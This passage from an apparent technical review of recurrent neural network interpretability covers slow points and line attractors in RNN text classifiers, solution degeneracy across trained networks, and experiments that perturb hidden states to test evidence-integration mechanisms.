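A classifier can tolerate more drift than these networks because it only has to preserve the winning class. If a slow triangle has one stable point near each corner, and the boundaries between their basins of attraction coincide with the class boundaries, drift erases the original margin between the classes but preserves the winning class. Drift does harm only if more evidence arrives after the margin has shrunk or grown, because the network then adds that evidence to the wrong total.

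Maheswaranathan and Sussillo in effect tested this memory by adding 50 padding tokens to the end of every Yelp review. Test accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews, so the GRU kept nearly all its answers for 50 more steps. They attribute the small loss to a recency effect. A positive or negative word affects the score most at first, and its effect settles to a lasting value over about 50 tokens, so words near the end of a review count for more. The GRU also gave words at the beginning extra weight in its running total, because its initial state lay off the line in a direction that amplifies sentiment.

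Slow points can also serve as memory without an exact fixed point. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) trained 40-unit networks to remember two numbers and output their sum. In one version, they restricted the recurrent weights so that the network's memory was described by a single variable, κ, whose drift they could calculate directly. Training produced an approximate line attractor covering the possible sums from 0 to 2, along which κ drifted very slowly but its speed was not exactly zero.

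They also studied how such structures form. In one unrestricted network, accuracy stayed low for about 120 passes through the training data, then rose abruptly just after the slow points rearranged. A training rule that encouraged activity to stay consistent over time shortened this initial period. These results link slow structure to the network's ability to do the task more closely than finding the structure in a trained network would. However, a memory task with two numbers is much simpler than news classification.

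### One task, several solutions

Even a correct account of one network may not apply to another. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks with identical hyperparameters that solved the same task in qualitatively different ways. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021), networks trained on the same memory task used four separate stable points, a slow surface around a single fixed point, or a repeating cycle. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, and recommends checking several independent runs before treating a feature as part of the mechanism.

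The most systematic measurements come from Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 vanilla networks on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves and tracking a position. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random weights to nearly the same final error, then compared them in three ways:

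- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next step in an expanded space, and measured the distance between the rules after the best rotation or reflection.
- For weights, they measured the distance between recurrent matrices after renumbering the units to match as well as possible.
- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or the delay and measured how much the errors varied between networks.

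The table shows how each change affected the differences between networks.

| Change in training | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Richer feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| More hidden units | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

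Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant when they varied the number of units. Without this control, feature learning tends to weaken as networks get wider, which can make their dynamics more varied.

These results give some reason to expect consistent solutions from the text classifiers of Aitken and colleagues, which had at least 128 units and a weight penalty, and more variety among the small, unpenalised intent networks trained on SNIPS. The comparison is loose, because Huang and colleagues used neither gated networks nor an L2 penalty. Their second row also gives a reason for caution when comparing simplexes, since it shows that training that makes dynamics more alike can make behaviour on longer sequences less alike.

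If many networks learn the same solution, this may reflect the training method more than the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* trained 40 standard networks per task, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight strengths. On a task that requires integrating one of two inputs, all 40 learned lines of slow points. Networks penalised for resembling earlier solutions used oscillating activity instead.

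The oscillating networks usually performed worse than the standard networks under the training conditions but sometimes better under harder ones. One was moderately better at integrating very noisy inputs. Another was better at remembering an angle when both the noise and the memory load were high, but much worse when the memory load was low. These differences suggest that the oscillating networks solved the tasks differently from the standard ones.

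The same experiments show why a plot along the readouts can mislead. In a task with three bits to remember, the standard networks' states formed a cube, while the alternative networks showed no cube in their leading principal components. But projecting the alternative networks' activity onto the readouts still produced a cube, because the eight correct outputs form one. Similarly, in a plot of the logits of any accurate three-class network, each class occupies its own region, whatever mechanism the network uses.

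### Why ordinary training favours persistent memory

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, explain part of the preference for slow points. They study a linear network that receives one brief input of size z and has to output z after a delay. Many networks can do this, so the researchers look for the one that minimises

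total squared activity + λ × (squared size of the recurrent and input weights)

When the weight penalty λ is large, keeping the weights small matters most. For all but short delays, the best network then stores z along one persistent direction, which the input and the readout share. This is essentially a line attractor. Gradient descent from small initial weights reaches a similar solution even without an explicit penalty.

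When λ is small, the best networks pass a weak signal through a sequence of directions that amplify it in time for the readout, rather than keeping activity high throughout the delay. The directions with the most variance are therefore not the ones with the greatest influence on the output. Suppose the signal starts at 0.01 in one direction and grows to 1 in the readout direction. The squared activity in the first direction is a ten-thousandth of that in the last, but adding 0.01 to the early signal doubles the output.

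The participation ratio of the activity wouldn't show this change of mechanism. As λ fell, the recurrent weights used many more directions, but the ratio stayed low because the final, amplified signal dominated the variance. The dimension of the activity rose as λ fell only when Qian and Pehlevan also penalised sensitivity to noise.

Text classifiers trained with an L2 penalty are closer to the small-weight case, so this theory supports the view that they store evidence in persistent directions. But the theory covers a single number presented at the start, while a classifier has to keep updating its total as it reads.

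### Following the geometry through time

PCA on pooled states also discards their order in time. If every hidden-state path ran backwards, the components and the participation ratio would be the same. Colouring the points by time helps, but it doesn't show how a small change in the input would alter a path.

Pellegrino and Chadwick measure this directly. Let κ be some adjustable feature of the input, such as the strength of a stimulus, and let A be the change in the hidden state per small change in κ. In their continuous-time networks, A starts at zero and follows

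dA/dt = (W φ'(x) - I) A + B du/dκ

where x is the network's state, u is the input, W and B are the recurrent and input weights, and φ' is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the units' activation function. The squared length of A is one entry of what geometers call the pullback metric. It shows how far apart the network places two slightly different inputs at each moment. When this distance changes with time or with position, the network is warping its representation of the input.

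In a task where a context signal determines which of two inputs matters, the network gradually compressed differences in the irrelevant input. In a task that requires recalling several items in order, the geometry changed so that different memories became available at different times. Pooling hidden states across time would blend these stages together.

The equivalent calculation for a text classifier would be

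A_t = J_rec A_{t-1} + J_inp dx_t/dκ

where κ could be a factor that scales one word's vector. In an ideal evidence counter, A jumps when the network reads the word and then stays constant, and it is the same whether the classes are tied or far apart. A network that pushes documents towards the corners would behave differently. Let m be the lead of one class over another, scaled to lie between -1 and 1, and suppose that the final position is tanh(3m). A small amount of extra evidence then moves the final state about 100 times as far when m is 0 as when m is 1. Measuring A could therefore distinguish integration from collapse within a single document.

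### Moving the hidden state

The most direct test is to change the hidden state partway through a document and see whether the answer changes as predicted. For an ideal simplex with readouts of length 1, moving the state a distance a towards corner i raises that class's score by a and lowers every other score by a/(N-1). Class i therefore overtakes class j when

a > (N-1)(s_j - s_i)/N

In the earlier toy-language example, a document with three A words, one B word and no C words had scores of 2.5, -0.5 and -2. The gap between A and B is 3, and each unit the state moves towards corner B narrows it by 1.5, so the state has to move more than 2 units to change the answer. If each B word moves the state one unit, two more B words would produce a tie.

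If the network integrates evidence, two more results should follow. The same push along the simplex should have the same effect on the final scores whether it comes early or late in the document, while a network that responds mainly to recent words would lose the effect of an early push. An equally large push at right angles to the simplex should fade within a few tokens and leave the answer unchanged, unless it lies in a direction that modifies the meaning of later words. Aitken and colleagues did not intervene in this way, and no published experiment appears to have moved a text classifier's state along its class simplex and compared the results with these predictions.

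*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes a related intervention in other networks, whose hidden states normally form separate clusters, one for each state of a simple grammar. When random noise was added to the hidden states in 1,000 trials on one grammar, they returned to the right cluster within about two steps. This is strong evidence for discrete memory. A network with a continuous simplex should instead correct displacements away from the simplex but preserve those along it.

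*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* reports interventions on a circuit of neurons believed to switch the hidden state between two clusters. Suppressing these neurons or their noise-driven input stopped the switches. Strengthening the circuit made the state overshoot the opposite cluster. Manipulating neurons outside the circuit left the switching intact, so the effect was specific to the proposed mechanism.

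An immediate change in the output alone doesn't establish such a mechanism. Schuessler and colleagues pushed the states of networks trained to produce a rhythmic output, either along the readout weights or along the first principal component. In an oblique network, whose readout weights lie almost perpendicular to its main activity, a push along those weights sent the output to about 80, far outside its normal range. The output later returned to the same rhythm. A test on a text classifier should therefore let the network keep reading after the push and measure its final answer.

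Large artificial changes to a hidden state can also produce states that the network never reaches on its own. *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes an alternative for image classifiers. The researchers ran one copy of a network on the original image and another on an altered image, then inserted recurrent signals from the second copy into the first. As a control, they shuffled the elements of the inserted signal, which preserved its size but changed its direction. For a text classifier, one could copy the hidden state reached after a Sports item into a network halfway through a Business item.

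### The networks studied so far

Aitken and colleagues tested GRUs, LSTMs and UGRNNs, and the SNIPS experiments added small vanilla networks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found similar context effects in all three gated types, but their vanilla network had no clear modifier subspace. Its accuracy on Yelp was 92.96%, slightly below the bag-of-words model, and shuffling the words made little difference. In theory, a vanilla network could implement the same mechanism, so they suspect that it is harder to train to do so.

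None of these experiments covers transformers, which don't need to keep all the evidence in one running state. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suggested future work on networks with attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier words. Aitken and colleagues hoped their approach would eventually help explain language models, but noted that integration alone can't solve tasks such as language modelling or translation.
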